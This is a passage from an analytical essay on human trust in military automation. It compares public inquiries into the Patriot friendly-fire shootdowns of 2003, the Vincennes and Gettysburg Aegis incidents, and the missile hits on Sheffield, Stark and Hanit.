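The battalion had good reason to check, because Riggs had repeatedly seen false missile tracks on its screens in the weeks before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the command post shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), Riggs later reported that false tracks had appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, and that soldiers had only malfunctioning mobile phones for comparing tracks with other batteries. A battery in Jordan had met the same problem before the war, but nobody passed its experience on to the units in Kuwait. Raytheon's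 trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

The sources disagree about what was on Echo's screen. In Central Command's account, the batteries detected White's aircraft and mistook it for a missile. In 2017 Hawley wrote that electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track and that there was no ballistic missile. In this account, the interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be there. Hawley's earlier papers had said only that the aircraft was misclassified.

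How the crew should be judged depends partly on whether Echo was tracking a real jet or a phantom. The speed display would probably have exposed the mistake if the track was a real jet, but a phantom's speed might have looked just like a missile's. Interference would also make the agreement between batteries far less reassuring than it seemed, because radars that disturb one another do not give independent readings.

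### The order to make the launchers ready

Hawley also gives the fullest account of why the missiles were fired. After the loss of the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted to check again before firing. A battery could then stay in automatic mode without firing. The tactical director ordered the launchers to ready only as preparation, but this removed the safeguard, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley leaves open whether the director had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode or never knew.

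The account is plausible, but some parts are better supported than others. Riggs had published much the same sequence in February 2004. His sources said an officer at the command post ordered Echo to bring its launchers up to operate, which "cocked the gun" for an automated launch.

Central Command's summary followed that December, and two news reports of it differ on this point. The Washington Post wrote that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make it a deliberate shot. NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary, in which the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and two interceptors then launched. The quotation is better evidence than the paraphrase, and it fits Hawley's version. According to the summary, soldiers also violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but it gives no details.

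An order about the launchers' status therefore almost certainly came before the launch. Only Riggs and Hawley say that the launch then followed automatically. Only Hawley says that the director did not intend to fire, and this would be a case of mode confusion only if he is right. He was well placed to know, because he had read documents from the Army's boards and had spoken to the officer who led its inquiry. But he published his account 14 years after the event and cited no document for it. All these versions may also come from the same Army investigation.

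Two details fit less well. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley dated the standby practice to after both shootdowns, which would be too late to explain the second. Riggs's sources also said another battery received "orders to launch" minutes later, though they may have been using the phrase loosely.

According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias, and the timing supports him. If White's father was right about the ten seconds, the director would have had to realise that the missiles had been launched, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and order an abort before the missiles hit. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

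### What the inquiries blamed

The Board of Inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss and did not rank them. Five concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training, IFF procedures, and the battery's isolation. The other three were the Tornado's transponder, the routing of aircraft past Patriot batteries, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's much narrower public statement attributed the misidentification to the British transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The Board's list is more persuasive, partly because it includes several British failings.

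The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents but warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The shared air picture was weak because Patriot, Aegis and AWACS radar aircraft lacked the links needed to exchange and match their tracks, which people assumed they did routinely. The third was the mismatch already described, between a largely automatic protocol that crews had learned to trust and a sky full of friendly aircraft.

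All three apply to the Tornado. The second fits the F/A-18 less well, because there the batteries and the command post were in contact, and that contact helped spread the mistake. A better-connected system would have helped White only if it had added information the Patriot radars did not already share, such as the Navy's knowledge of where its aircraft were.

In the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory read documents from the boards, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence centre in Texas, and watched crews train. Hawley names two main causes. The first was "undisciplined automation" by Patriot's designers, a practice Parasuraman and Riley had called abuse. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. The second was misuse, specifically automation bias,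 in a branch whose culture emphasised "trusting the system without question".

The team put little of the blame on the operators, who in its view had done what the Army had taught them. Major General Vane, who commissioned the study, had already complained of "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached the point where the incidents were almost inevitable, not to have them dissected again after the boards had done so. The team's diagnosis is well informed, but it mostly explains where the excessive trust came from. The team largely assumed that the two crews had this trust and did not really test whether they were biased.

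McCarthy used the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's method, which treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst works out which constraints would have kept the system safe, such as "friendly aircraft must be properly identified", and then asks at each level of command why nobody enforced them. McCarthy analyzed the Tornado shootdown at each level from the battery and the aircrew up to the combined headquarters in Qatar.

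Battalion headquarters deliberately let the battery operate without a data link so that it could protect ground troops from missiles while its equipment was in transit. The battery had no Mode 1 codes and no outside air picture, so it could identify friendly aircraft only through Mode 4. Headquarters could still have sent narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile over the voice relay, for the crew to type in by hand, but it did not. McCarthy could not determine whether anyone had considered the danger to friendly aircraft.

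The thesis shows where a safeguard was missing better than it explains why. It relies on the published British and American summaries, with no new interviews or data, and it sometimes infers a failure from the accident itself. For example, its main reason for calling the liaison officers between the air and land headquarters apparently ineffective is that coordination failed.

### Was it automation bias?

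Automation bias may explain only part of the two shootdowns, because it is not clear how much checking of their own either crew could have done. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and fired because the system had labeled the track a missile. They could get little from an IFF query, and their relay was probably too slow. They could have waited, but if the missile had been real, they might have lost the radar and possibly their lives. At Karbala, Echo's missiles launched before anyone had checked the track's speed, although the battalion had been seeing false tracks for weeks. If Hawley is right about the order, nobody there decided to accept the machine's advice, and the launch itself was a case of mode confusion. Trust in the track would still explain why the director wanted the launchers ready.

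Riggs's sources also described two episodes in which crews did not defer to the machine. Minutes after White's death, the screens at Alpha battery, about 100 miles to the south, relabeled his wingman's F/A-18 from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Alpha had more time than Echo. Despite the orders to launch, its officers examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had the authority to shoot, but its crew no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

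These episodes are evidence against a fixed habit of deference, since crews from the same battalion checked the system when they had time and stopped trusting it when they had reason to. They do not completely clear Echo. Fifteen missiles at once would make almost anyone suspicious, and by then the crew may have heard about White. Alpha's check also suggests that the flight data could reveal a false label, at least in that case. But the evidence is weak because it all comes from anonymous sources, and Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

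Faulty classification is the only cause that both shootdowns certainly share. It explains why the crews saw a missile symbol, which theories about their psychology cannot. The problem also occurred with other crews. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report that found very high fratricide levels in tests in the early 1990s, and the military confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot with simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s. But faulty classification does not explain why the people in the shelter didn't catch the mistake the way Alpha's officers did.

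The Tornado's transponder failed, and a reply would have saved the aircraft. But if Mode 4 worked as poorly as the Defense Science Board found, many friendly aircraft must have gone unidentified during the war, and Patriot crews shot down very few of them. A missing reply led to a shootdown only in combination with the broad criteria and permission to fire in self-defence. None of these accounts reports a fault in White's transponder, and if the track was a phantom, there was no transponder to reply.

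The role of inexperience is harder to assess. FlightGlobal called the Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado newly trained, and Hawley found that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, but the Board of Inquiry considered the crew fully trained. Both descriptions can be true, because the training had covered generic threats and hardly touched on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. An Army board similarly called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Experience gained in that training might not have helped much. Echo's brigade commander had called it a great battery, though in remarks to a television crew.

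Doctrine explains more of the crews' behaviour than inexperience does. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the crew that shot down the Tornado followed that training and stayed within the rules of engagement. Doctrine explains less of the Karbala shootdown, where Central Command found that soldiers had broken the procedures for obtaining launch status.

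Doctrine and automation bias are compatible explanations, because operators taught to trust the software behave the same way as operators biased towards it. They differ over whether the Army or the operators trusted it too much. The case against the Army is strong, because it had test results showing that Patriot misclassified tracks and still sent out crews who believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The case against the individual operators is much weaker. They had not seen those results, and in the Tornado's case they had no transponder signal from the aircraft and only about a minute to discover that their instructors were wrong.

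## Accident inquiries: the Aegis ships Vincennes and Gettysburg

At Karbala, none of the Patriot battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody could check the crew's memories against what the screens had shown. Investigators could make that check after the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. Tapes from the ship's Aegis system recorded its position, height and transponder replies second by second, along with most of the buttons the operators pressed.

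Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), includes comments by General George Crist, who headed Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three considered the decision to fire reasonable given what the captain, Will Rogers, had been told, but they disagreed about which of the crew's errors had mattered.

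### Seven minutes over the Gulf

*Vincennes* had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes when the Airbus took off at 10:17 a.m., 27 minutes late. Iran's air force used the same airfield and had just moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had also warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Of the 150 aircraft that American ships in the Gulf had challenged by radio in the previous month, 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial.

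The radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. About three minutes later, crew members heard it identified as an F-14 over the ship's internal circuits. *Vincennes* broadcast warnings on two distress frequencies, but the airliner's pilots were probably not listening to the civilian one, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. One of the ship's guns then jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment around the combat information centre, the room from which officers fight the ship.

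The crew considered that the aircraft might be civilian. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the air-warfare coordinator had a sailor check the airline timetable, who overlooked the flight because of the dark room, a time-zone difference and the late departure. One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

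Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. At 10:24:05, with the aircraft about ten miles away, he turned the firing key, and the first missile hit 38 seconds later.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode 3, code 6760, throughout | Mode 2, code 1100, and Mode 3, code 6675 |
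| Height at 15 miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet, according to one air controller |
| Height at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Flight path | Inside the airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre line | Turning towards the American ships |

The public heard the crew's version first. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal air corridor.

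### The transponder reply

Military aircraft use Mode 2, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode 3. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft that could reply in Mode 2, but the identification supervisor on *Vincennes* saw a Mode 2 reply with code 1100. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor announced a possible F-14.

The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. When the supervisor selected the airliner's track to interrogate it, he also set the distance from which his equipment would accept replies. That distance did not follow the airliner, so he had to update it by hand. He did not do so for almost 90 seconds, and the equipment was still accepting replies from near the runway after the airliner had left. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, which would have let the ship receive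 a reply from a parked aircraft.

The supervisor had a real reading but attached it to the wrong aircraft. This resembles mode confusion because he was wrong about what his equipment was doing, although the setting involved was a distance, not a mode. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the listening distance follow the selected track automatically.

The crew had a chance to catch the mistake when the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air picture, interrogated the aircraft again after the Mode 2 report and got only a Mode 3 reply. He remained convinced that it was an F-14. The missing Mode 2 reply should have cast doubt on the only electronic evidence that the aircraft was a fighter, although a Mode 3 reply does not prove that an aircraft is civilian.

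### The descent that never happened

The coordinator was also the main source of the reports that the aircraft was diving. Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, the coordinator began reporting a descent, although his own console showed a climb.

Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy to explain the discrepancy. They proposed *scenario fulfilment*, in which a person who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking and expected it to dive. Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator had simply confused height with range, which really was falling.

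Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, describes the main objection to scenario fulfilment, which is that five people at five consoles remembered the aircraft descending. Rogers later quoted a Navy medical team, which had spent three days with the crew, as finding it "highly implausible" that so many experienced operators would share the same distortion. Five psychologists told Congress that stress had contributed to the shootdown, but they relied on the published inquiry, so their testimony adds little independent evidence.

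The objection would be strong if the five had read their displays independently, but Crowe doubted that they had. The coordinator was calling out reports on a shared circuit at every opportunity, and by the end he was shouting. One operator who reported a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet had a console that did not display height. Memory probably added to the confusion, because the airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only about 33 seconds after the missile hit it. One person's misreading, repeated over the circuit and mixed with what operators saw afterwards, could account for most of the testimony.

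A rival theory is that a reassigned track number misled the crew. *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS *Sides* numbered it 4131. Aegis correctly recognised the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on *Vincennes* who called up the old number would then have seen that aircraft's data. According to Roberts, Air Force captain Kristen Dotterway argued in a 1992 thesis that the crew had watched an American A-6 descend and mistaken it for the airliner.

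The speeds give the theory some support. The airliner never flew much faster than 385 knots before the missile hit, but crew members reported 445, and Aegis tracked the distant aircraft at 448. Fogarty's reason for ruling out a mix-up is also incomplete. He found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but an operator could still have called up 4474.

The timing fits this explanation poorly, though. In the inquiry's timeline, only one operator called up 4474, for five seconds, when the aircraft was above 11,000 feet. The system dropped that track about 40 seconds later, before the airliner came within 15 miles and the coordinator's false reports began. The tapes did not preserve what Rogers and his two chief assistants selected on their consoles, so the swap may have misled someone earlier, but it does not explain the reports Rogers heard just before he fired.

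### Automation bias or rejection of correct output?

Writers on automation often cite *Vincennes* as a case of automation bias, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use it in *What is Human in Judgment?* to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

Aegis did not label the aircraft civilian at any point in the inquiry's timeline. An operator entered it as "unknown assumed enemy" because a standing order required that label for every track that began in Iran. The order also contained criteria for commercial aircraft, but censors removed them from the published report. Another operator later typed in an F-14 tag, which appeared on the large screen. One automatic rule in use that day could assign identities, but it could only assign "assumed enemy", and only to tracks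 faster than 1,150 knots.

Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this was still left to human judgement. The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* reported at the time that Pentagon experts had known for years that no such weapon had a sure way to identify targets that were out of sight.

Kahn and colleagues' claim is better supported if "output" means the height. Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew acted on reports that it was diving. That counts as disuse, because the crew would have done better to use the display. There is little sign of algorithm aversion, which requires someone to reject the machine's advice. According to Crist, Rogers's chief air-defence adviser did not try to confirm the reports of a dive on the console in front of him. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because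 I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Rogers was following the gunboats on the large screen, which could not show height.

The main evidence for automation bias is that the supervisor accepted the Mode 2 reply without checking which aircraft had sent it. Once an operator had entered "F-14" into the system, Crist wrote, the label became a "positive, authoritative identification". Others may have deferred to a person's guess because the system displayed it. But the adviser's testimony points more towards excessive trust in colleagues. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer into the advisory post and left a less experienced one as air-warfare coordinator, which removed a second check on the petty officers' reports.

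Fogarty, Crowe and Crist disagreed about whether correct data would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. Crowe thought the false reports made little difference, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still flying towards the ship and ignoring its warnings. Crist thought the report of a dive might have been pivotal. Fogarty and Crist have the better case, since Rogers had already held his fire once for lack of evidence. A climbing aircraft with no military reply and no fighter radar would have given him more reason to wait.

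Two crew members on *Sides*, which had a less advanced system than Aegis, recalled judging that the track was a regular passenger flight. Their captain, David Carlson, decided it was no threat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study*, he thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. But *Sides*, unlike *Vincennes*, was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for the ship.

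### Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. This time the ship's picture of the air was itself faulty. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later with names and many conclusions blacked out. The fullest public accounts, which both quote the investigation, are TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and an article in Marine Corps Times.

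*Gettysburg* was responsible for the air defence of the strike group around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had rejoined three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning that day's attack on Houthi forces in Yemen.

The attack began around 5 p.m. The ship was without Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis retaliated with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Navy had expected, and commanders sent some of the strike jets to help stop them. The change surprised the captain of *Gettysburg*, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

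As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on *Gettysburg* came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The ship's IFF was not working, and the watch team did not know it. Crew members tagged the two F/A-18s "unknown", and the jets were then mistaken for Houthi cruise missiles.

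Marine Corps Times puts the launches at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, while TWZ's account implies they happened about half an hour earlier. The two crew members of the first jet watched a missile turn towards them, ejected before it hit, and survived. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. Meanwhile, the strike group's lawyer had noticed friendly symbols on what was supposed to be an enemy missile. But the group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ writes that people on *Gettysburg* ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Ignoring a call would suggest too much confidence in the identification, while not hearing it would be a communication failure. The two launches came about a minute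 apart, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet.

The investigators concluded that "the decision to shoot was wrong" given all the information available to the captain. They called it "neither responsible nor prudent" but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives a narrower explanation, citing too little joint training, weak backup for the captain and a lack of cohesion in the group. As with the Tornado, the short official statement is a poor guide to the causes. It leaves out the equipment, although a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet.

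### Overtrust or ignorance?

Investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This is overtrust as defined here, because the crew trusted the two systems more than their condition that night warranted. But the crew may have been wrong about whether IFF was on and working, rather than about how reliable it is when it works. A clear warning that IFF was down would help such a crew more than advice to be more sceptical of automation.

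How far ignorance excuses the crew depends on what they knew about earlier failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that working IFF gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friend. If IFF is down, silence is equally likely from both and reveals nothing. Suppose the crew doesn't know which is the case but, after weeks of faults, puts the chance of a failure at 30%:

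chance of silence from a friend = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.335

Silence is now only about three times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. A crew that knew of the faults should therefore have treated silence as weak evidence of a missile, even without knowing that IFF was down at that moment.

Several watchstanders told investigators that IFF had often failed, with out-of-date returns and replies that the system did not match to tracks. Link 16 had been deteriorating for weeks. But crew members had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command. The error was mostly ignorance for operators who had not heard about the failures, but it is better described as complacency for anyone who knew and did not make sure that the watch team checked the equipment. The investigators placed Hodges closer to the second group because they found that he could have understood and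 mitigated the faults. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

### Did the Navy calibrate its crews better than the Army?

Some analysts contrast Aegis with Patriot to argue that organisational culture determines how well crews calibrate their trust. On this view, the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the software, while the Navy taught Aegis crews to understand it and keep control of it.

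Hawley's findings about Patriot training give this view some support, as does Crowe's description of identification on Aegis ships as a job for people. On *Vincennes*, the operators had to complete a sequence of commands before the missiles could launch. The air-warfare coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons, and a colleague requested guidance for the missiles more than 20 times before the system accepted the request. An Aegis crew using that setting could not have launched by accident as easily as Echo battery apparently did at Karbala.

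However, a crew can keep control of a system and still calibrate its trust poorly. The crew of *Vincennes* kept control but relied too little on an accurate altitude display. The *Gettysburg* case is even harder to reconcile with the claim, because its crew relied on equipment that had been failing for weeks. The Patriot battalion at Karbala had also seen false tracks for weeks without an effective response. Both ships' crews showed what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that their trust did not follow what the equipment could do at the time.

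The Navy's overall record may still be better. Between October 2023 and the shootdown, Houthi forces tried to attack its ships more than 200 times, whereas Patriot crews destroyed two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements in 2003. But attempted attacks are not the same as engagements, and the comparison mixes different weapons, threats and software from different decades. Even a much lower rate of fratricide would not show that culture was the cause. The *Gettysburg* shootdown shows that whatever advantage the Navy's culture provides can fail when a ship has barely worked with its strike group and its watch team does not know which systems are down. It does not prove that Navy crews are generally as badly calibrated as Patriot crews were in 2003.

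## Accident inquiries: ships hit with their defences off or unheeded

The crews of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* fired when they should have waited. Missiles hit three other warships that had used no weapon or decoy to defend themselves: the British destroyer HMS *Sheffield* in 1982, the American frigate USS *Stark* in 1987 and the Israeli corvette INS *Hanit* in 2006.

Crews leave defences unused for at least four reasons. Repeated false alarms may have led them to distrust a real one (the cry-wolf effect). They may be afraid of hitting friendly aircraft. Two of the ship's systems may not work properly at the same time because one interferes with the other. Or the crew may not expect an attack. Only the first of these is disuse caused by distrust of the machine. A more accurate alarm would help a crew that has learned to ignore the old one, but not a crew that leaves it off because it expects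 no attack.

### HMS Sheffield, 4 May 1982

During the Falklands War, an Argentine Super Étendard jet hit HMS *Sheffield* with an Exocet anti-ship missile, killing 20 people and injuring 26. The British government published the Board of Inquiry's findings 24 years later (MercoPress, *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public*, 2006). According to UK Defence Journal's *Peace and the Royal Navy*, the Board believed that with quick and correct reactions "it might have been possible to frustrate the attack".

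The captain was a submariner and the second-in-command a helicopter pilot. Both lacked experience in air defence, and neither was in the operations room. The anti-air warfare officer, Nick Batho, had also left it. According to the UK Defence Journal's summary, he was drinking coffee in the wardroom. Batho said in a 2006 statement that he had gone to the bridge to check the height of the clouds, looked up a document in his cabin, and stopped in the wardroom on the way back to reassure people who had heard little news. The Turkish defence site STRASAM republished an edited version of his statement as *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War*.

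The clouds mattered because Batho expected Argentina to attack with bombs. Secret intelligence reports had said that Argentina owned air-launched Exocets but had not yet integrated them with its Super Étendards. A pilot dropping bombs has to see the ship, so low cloud would protect it. Batho thought that even in clear weather the crew would have ample warning.

The task force had been on alert for several days without seeing an Argentine aircraft. Ships had repeatedly reported detecting the Super Étendard's radar, using the code word "Condor", but each time the source was a British Sea Harrier. Batho says this made everyone more sceptical of Condor reports. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the task group, also recalled several false alarms that day and a reluctance to respond with chaff rockets, which release clouds of metallic strips that give a missile's radar false targets.

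The real warning came from another destroyer, HMS *Glasgow*. *Sheffield* was poorly placed to detect the radar on its own, because its satellite communication terminal jammed the frequency band that the radar used. Batho called using the terminal a calculated risk, taken to collect the ship's messages after days of inactivity. He expected a colleague to silence it as soon as a Condor report arrived. He thinks the colleague did so, because an operator identified the Exocet's seeker, though only after the impact. The interference explains why the crew depended on *Glasgow*'s warning, but not how they responded to it.

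A loudspeaker call brought Batho back to the operations room, where he heard about the report and immediately asked whether any British fighters were on that bearing. There were none, which ruled out the usual innocent explanation. A crew holding back only because of earlier false alarms should now have acted. The missile director was trying and failing to lock on to a target, but Batho did not fire chaff. He says this was because the ship had only 48 rockets, enough for three patterns of 16, and because he still expected bombs, which a pilot aims by eye.

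False alarms probably explain some of the delay. Saving chaff was also partly sensible, since firing a full pattern at every Condor report would have left none for the fourth. But the crew could have silenced the satellite terminal and filled the empty seats in the operations room at every report without using anything up.

The mistaken belief about the threat explains more. It led Batho to leave the room, made even a genuine Condor report less urgent, and removed the main reason to fire chaff. Much of the evidence for this comes from Batho himself, who was answering public blame long after the event and for whom faulty intelligence is a convenient explanation. Still, he admits a "serious error of judgement" in leaving his post, and he checked the clouds, as an officer who expected bombs would.

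Fear of friendly fire played a smaller part, mostly before the attack. Argentina had destroyers of *Sheffield*'s class, so the task force prohibited the ship from locking its radar on to Sea Harriers, presumably because a pilot might have mistaken it for an enemy. This left almost no live targets for a crew that had already had too little air-defence practice on its previous deployment, in the Gulf.

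### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

Five years later, an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocets at *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 of the crew. The best account is Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation of June 1987, available from the US Navy (2018) with its opinions blacked out. A congressional committee also investigated, but U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes Sharp's work as more authoritative because he questioned all the participants, while the committee's staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

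An American radar aircraft had been tracking the Mirage for about an hour. The captain, Glenn Brindel, had told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer in charge of the combat information centre, to watch it closely.

| Local time | Iraqi aircraft | On *Stark* |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | Flying south | The Phalanx operator goes to the toilet and is still away when the missiles hit |
| 20:58 | 70 nautical miles away | The ship's own radar detects it; Brindel has just left the bridge for his cabin |
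| 21:03 | 43 miles away | An operator asks to send a radio warning; Moncrief says "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices the turn |
| 21:07 | Fires the first missile at 22.5 miles | A lookout takes the light for a surface contact; Moncrief notices the turn and sends for Brindel, whom nobody can find |
| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | The crew sends two radio warnings and arms the chaff launchers |
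| 21:09 | | A lookout reports an incoming missile, but the report does not reach Moncrief; both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

Three days after the attack, Brindel explained why the Phalanx gun had not fired. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said the crew normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, and that they were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit. He also said he had been in the command centre at the time.

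Sharp's findings contradict both statements. Brindel was in his cabin, and the gun stayed in stand-by throughout the attack because nobody had switched it even to manual. Fear of hitting friendly forces is a good reason to avoid automatic mode, but it cannot explain why the gun was in stand-by or why the operator's seat was empty, since in manual mode the gun fires only on a person's command. Sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* said the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm in manual mode too.

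Even on the right setting, the Phalanx might not have protected the ship. It stood near the stern, and the missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, close to the edge of the area that the ship's structure blocked from the gun. The crew needed to turn the ship to "unmask" the gun, but *Stark* held the same course from the first radar contact until the second hit.

The gun was also in doubtful condition. A badly connected wire had intermittently made it fail one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it for calibration since March, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in approved areas. Brindel knew about the test failures but did not report them to the fleet because his combat systems officer had told him the gun would work in an emergency mode. As on *Gettysburg*, known faults had gone unreported, although nothing shows that the wiring fault would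 have stopped the gun from firing.

The clearest case of distrust involved the SLQ-32, a receiver that detects the radars of aircraft and missiles. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, calls it the Navy's primary electronic-warfare system for protecting ships against missiles. The main operator had turned off its audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. A missile symbol should still have appeared on the screen, but neither operator saw one.

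The audible alarm might not have helped. The U.S. Naval Institute's article suggests that the receiver's stored description of the Exocet may have been faulty or out of date, in which case the alarm may not have sounded. Some analysts thought the missile's radar switched on only in the last seconds of flight, and the sailor who armed the chaff launchers needed about 45 seconds to do so. Moncrief had also learned from the receiver, seven minutes before the first hit, that the Mirage's radar had locked on to the ship, and he still waited. Since that warning changed so little, distrust of the silenced alarm can explain only a small part of the failure.

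The belief that no attack would come explains much more. Sharp found that Moncrief had little or no belief that an attack was possible, and that the watch was organised to collect data for a routine report on the aircraft. Iraqi jets had flown 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. The jets flew over American warships every day, and the crews of the radar aircraft called the jets "strike support" instead of "hostile". An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that Brindel had no reason to suspect that the pattern was about to change.

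That experience was weaker evidence than it seemed. It did not rule out a real risk, just as a machine's long flawless run does not, and many of those missions probably went nowhere near an American ship. The crew also had explicit warnings. A briefing in February had described a deliberate attack as unlikely but an indiscriminate one as a significant danger. Two messages in the days before the attack described Iraqi ship-attack flights in the central Gulf, and Iraqi aircraft had made two more of these flights that morning.

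The findings contain no evidence that one of *Stark*'s systems jammed another, as happened on *Sheffield*. The closest parallel is that the ship's own structure blocked the gun's line of fire, but a crew that expected an attack would have turned the ship to clear it.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, the second missile caused the casualties, and even very late chaff might have diverted it. Sharp, however, judged the first missile more damaging, even though it did not explode, because it carried burning propellant further into the ship. Three of the dead appeared to have been killed by the first missile's heat or flames.

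The House Armed Services Committee's *Staff investigation into the Iraqi attack on the USS Stark* (1987), quoted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), concluded that the crew could not have ruled out a hit, but that steps they did not take could have made one less likely.

### INS Hanit, 14 July 2006

Two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, an anti-ship missile fired from the Lebanese coast hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four of its crew. The ship carried interceptor missiles and a Phalanx gun, but its automatic missile defences were not active. The Israeli navy had not expected Hezbollah to have such a missile.

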